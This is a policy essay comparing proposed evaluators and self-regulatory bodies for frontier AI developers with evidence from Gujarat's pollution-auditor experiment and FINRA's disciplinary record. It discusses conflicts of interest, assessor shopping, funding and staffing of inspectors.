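Most of the AI proposals of 2026 rely on outside evaluators, and several would have developers pay them. The best evidence on this arrangement comes from polluting factories in Gujarat, India. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that changed who chose and paid the factories' auditors.

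### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered highly polluting plants to have a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure air and water pollution, and report to the state's pollution board. The board certified auditors and could decertify them for false reports, and no auditor could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

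Plants paid about $480 on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost around $800 to carry out. Many auditors therefore cannot have taken all the measurements they reported.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers put a randomly chosen half of them under a new system with four parts:

- A random draw decided which auditor each plant had to use.
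- A central fund paid auditors a flat fee of about $900, enough to do the work and make a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter earned $700.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked some plants under the usual system. Their readings for airborne particles show how the two systems differed:

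| Share of particle readings | Auditors' reports | Independent rechecks |
|---|---|---|
| Usual system, above the legal limit | 7 percent | 59 percent |
| Usual system, just below the limit | 73 percent | 19 percent |
| New system, just below the limit | 39 percent | 14 percent |

Across all pollutants, 29 percent of readings under the usual system falsely showed that a plant was within the limit. The new system cut these false readings by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the plants assigned to them under the new one, so the change did not come from using better auditors.

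The plants' average emissions then fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much readings typically vary). Most of the fall was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, which the board punishes hardest. The share of readings within the legal limits barely rose. The estimated fall in emissions depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the most extreme readings are capped.

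Duflo and colleagues cannot fully separate the effects of the four parts, because every plant in the new system got all four and the sample was too small to test each one alone. The parts also depend on one another. An auditor whom a plant did not choose could still take a bribe if nobody rechecked the readings. Rechecks would do less if plants kept choosing their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still attract customers. Reported pollution at plants in the new system jumped when accuracy began to affect auditors' pay, which is some evidence that the bonuses helped. But the researchers had not randomised the timing, so something else might have changed too.

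Gujarat adopted random assignment and fixed fees for auditors in January 2015. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), the state had not started independent on-site rechecks four years later. 3ie, which funded the study, suspects a shortage of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors. Governments may find it easier to adopt the parts of a reform that need no extra inspectors.

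Gujarat's auditors held a government certificate that they could lose for lying, but this threat did not keep them honest while the plants they audited chose and paid them. Licensing AI evaluators may therefore not be enough to keep them honest if the companies they evaluate choose and pay them.

### FINRA's record

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is the model for several AI proposals. It writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms and can bar people from the industry. The firms must join FINRA and fund it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises it.

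In 1996 the SEC censured FINRA's predecessor for doing too little about dealers who were coordinating prices on the Nasdaq stock market. The predecessor agreed to give people from outside the industry a majority on its board. FINRA's board now has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry.

*The Self-Regulation of Investment Bankers* (Tuch, 2015) covers every FINRA disciplinary case from January 2008 to June 2013. FINRA punished 4,116 people in that time, of whom 18 were investment bankers, the advisers who arrange mergers and share sales. Only 10 of the 18 had wronged a client. FINRA punished nobody for advice on the merger of a public company or on a registered share offering, the most important deals these bankers handle.

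Tuch found that bankers whom Delaware judges had criticised in rulings had clean disciplinary records, which suggests that punishments were not rare simply because there was little misconduct. Morrison and Wilhelm (2015) call his conclusions contestable and argue that many professional standards in banking arose without a regulator.

Industry funding can't be the whole explanation, because the same firms also funded the thousands of cases against other brokers. Tuch also blames FINRA's lack of expertise in investment banking, its limited power to demand documents, its very general rules and the bankers' high status. FINRA mostly waited for clients to complain, an approach that would work especially badly for AI because the people harmed by a dangerous model may never have been its customers.

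Other critics say that FINRA is soft on large firms. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, quotes FINRA's former enforcement chief, Brad Bennett, as saying that some larger brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to comply. Kahn also reports that FINRA gained the power to label risky brokerages "restricted" but labelled none in the first year. SLCG, a consultancy, thought at least 13 deserved the label, though it advises firms that handle securities lawsuits. According to the trade magazine Financial Advisor, a Boston Consulting Group report ordered by Congress found that the SEC, which supervises FINRA, had no consistent standards for assessing it. FINRA's chief replied that the SEC's programme was effective.

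There is also evidence in FINRA's favour. It punished about 750 people and 300 firms a year in the period Tuch studied, and *The Untouchables of Self-Regulation* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance) notes that some scholars have praised its vigour. Tuch would keep self-regulation and improve it, because an industry body can write more detailed rules than a government agency. He doubted that lawsuits or the SEC would make up for what FINRA missed. Nobody has run an experiment like Gujarat's on brokers, so we don't know whether a government agency would have done better with the same cases.

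### Hassabis's standards body

The standards body that Demis Hassabis proposed in July, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, would work in a similar way. The industry would provide most of its funding, which would have to be large enough to attract leading engineers and pay for computing. Its board would include independent experts and people from open-source AI, and Hassabis told Axios that independent members should have a majority (Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026)).

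The body would write the tests in consultation with developers at first, and later build its own secret tests so that developers could not train their models to pass them. At first, developers would voluntarily share models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", the government could require models to pass them before anyone offered those models in the United States. Hassabis gives no date and does not say who would decide that the tests were good enough. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, asked for independent audits and a clear plan for making review compulsory.

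Compulsory review would amount to a licence for each model, yet some people who dislike licensing have supported the plan. Kahn reports that David Sacks thought the plan better than direct government regulation, and that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful. Support from the companies the body would inspect makes it more important to ask how strict the body would be.

Unlike existing laws, the plan would count a model as "frontier" if it scored well enough on the body's tests, however much computing or money went into it. This would catch a powerful model trained cheaply, but it could also bring in a small start-up with an efficient method. Because the body would choose the tests, the companies paying for it might have a say in which rivals it covered. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, sees this danger and would leave the threshold to a government supervisor.

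Hassabis would also let the body coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers, which might be valuable in an emergency. But competitors who agree to slow down can also protect their existing products. Thomas says Congress would need to exempt safety cooperation from antitrust law.

### What became of the White House plan

The White House was considering something similar. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent regulator that would report to the SEC, according to a Bloomberg story reprinted in Claims Journal (*US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, 2026). President Trump had not yet reviewed the plan (ThinkAdvisor, *U.S. Considers Creating FINRA-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, 2026). Officials then circulated a draft executive order calling for a self-regulatory organisation for frontier developers, but the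 order had stalled by late August (The Information, *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*). Hassabis had hoped the body would be working before the end of 2026, which now looks very unlikely.

Such a body could also face a constitutional challenge. WLF (2026), a legal foundation, argues that FINRA is unconstitutional because it uses government power but its officials are not appointed as the Constitution requires. A federal district court rejected a broad challenge to FINRA by the brokerage Alpine Securities in April, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd, but it may be our best shot*. That article suggests ending any compulsory AI scheme after five years unless Congress renews it, to keep it from becoming a cartel for the largest developers.

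### Shopping for a lenient assessor

Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would license independent verification organisations (IVOs), but each very large developer would hire its own. In this respect the bill is closer to Gujarat's old system than to FINRA:

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the inspector | Who checks the inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, usual system | The plant | The plant | The pollution board, mostly on paper |
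| Gujarat, experiment | A central fund | A random draw | Engineering colleges, which repeat a fifth of the readings |
| FINRA | All brokerage firms | Nobody, because there is only one | The SEC |
| Hassabis's body | Mostly the industry | Nobody, because there would be only one | The federal government |
| FRONTIER Act | The developer | The developer | The government, which licenses the IVOs |

A brokerage that dislikes a FINRA decision can't switch to a more lenient body, but a developer unhappy with one IVO could hire another. A single body has a different weakness because all the firms paying for it may want it to be lenient.

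Shopping for an IVO can do harm even if every IVO is honest. Suppose a developer's precautions are inadequate, and each of five IVOs has a 10 percent chance of mistakenly approving them. If the IVO is assigned at random, the chance of approval is 10 percent. If the developer can consult all five and hire one that would approve, the chance rises to 41 percent, assuming the IVOs' mistakes are independent.

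The small number of customers makes the conflict of interest worse. If four developers are in the top tier and four IVOs compete for them, an IVO that loses one client may lose its whole income. Gujarat had 42 audit firms and hundreds of plants, so an auditor risked less of its income by upsetting one plant.

IVOs would also have reasons to be strict. One that approved a model shortly before a disaster could lose its licence and its reputation, and a developer might want a respected assessor to reassure its customers. But disasters are rare, while contracts come up for renewal regularly. Credit-rating agencies also depended on their reputations, and Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy point out in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that payment by the companies they rated helped undermine trust in them during the 2008 financial crisis. Anthropic's October draft would have offered even less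 protection, because its evaluators would certify themselves.

### Remedies when experts are scarce

Public funding would remove inspectors' financial dependence on developers, but it could leave inspection bodies unable to hire good AI engineers. Thomas puts such an engineer's pay at roughly $1 million a year and notes that Congress does not let civil servants earn that much. He proposes an industry body funded by a levy on companies that sell computing power. A levy of 0.1 percent on $100 billion of computing would pay for 100 engineers, and no single developer could threaten to withdraw the money. Nguyen and colleagues want money from outside the industry to fund the most sensitive work, deciding what counts as safe, and would let developers pay only for shared testing tools.

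Random assignment would stop developers from shopping for an assessor, and it wouldn't require cutting anyone's pay. Anthropic suggested it in its June framework but not in its October draft. The practical drawbacks are that each new assessor needs time to learn how a company works and is another outsider who sees its secrets. Assigning an IVO for three years at a time would reduce both problems and still take the choice away from the developer.

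Publishing the threshold for failure in advance leaves an assessor less room to be generous, but it is not enough on its own. Gujarat had a clear limit for every pollutant, and auditors simply reported readings just below it. For AI, a regulator could publish the threshold and keep the test questions secret, as Hassabis proposes for later tests.

Thomas wants independent governors to outnumber industry governors on the board by two or three, and would require a majority of the industry governors to approve each new independent one. This would help find people developers respect, but it would also let developers block anyone they expected to be tough.

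Limits on moving between regulator and industry conflict most directly with the need for expertise. An engineer who expects to work for a developer next year has a reason not to offend it. But if the law made her wait two years, she could lose $2 million in pay, and many good candidates would never join the regulator. Strict rules about past employers also exclude good candidates. Kahn reports that the Trump administration replaced its first choice to lead the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that tests AI models, because he had once worked for Anthropic. His successor resigned after about three months.

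Nguyen and colleagues would pair conflict-of-interest rules with scholarships and stable careers, so that evaluating AI becomes its own profession. This seems right but slow. In the meantime, Thomas would borrow engineers from developers to help draft rules. These engineers would bring current knowledge, but they might write their employers' methods into the standard. The 737 MAX showed the danger of a similar arrangement, in which Boeing's employees approved parts of their own company's aircraft. It would be safer to let the engineers advise on what is feasible and have others decide what to require.

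Experts are scarce, but rechecking a sample takes few of them. If the IVOs employed 200 people in total, a government team of about 40 could repeat a fifth of their work. The team could rerun a test of whether a model can break into a computer system, much as the engineering colleges repeated pollution readings. It would find it harder to check an IVO's judgement that a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, because two honest experts could reach opposite conclusions from the same tests.
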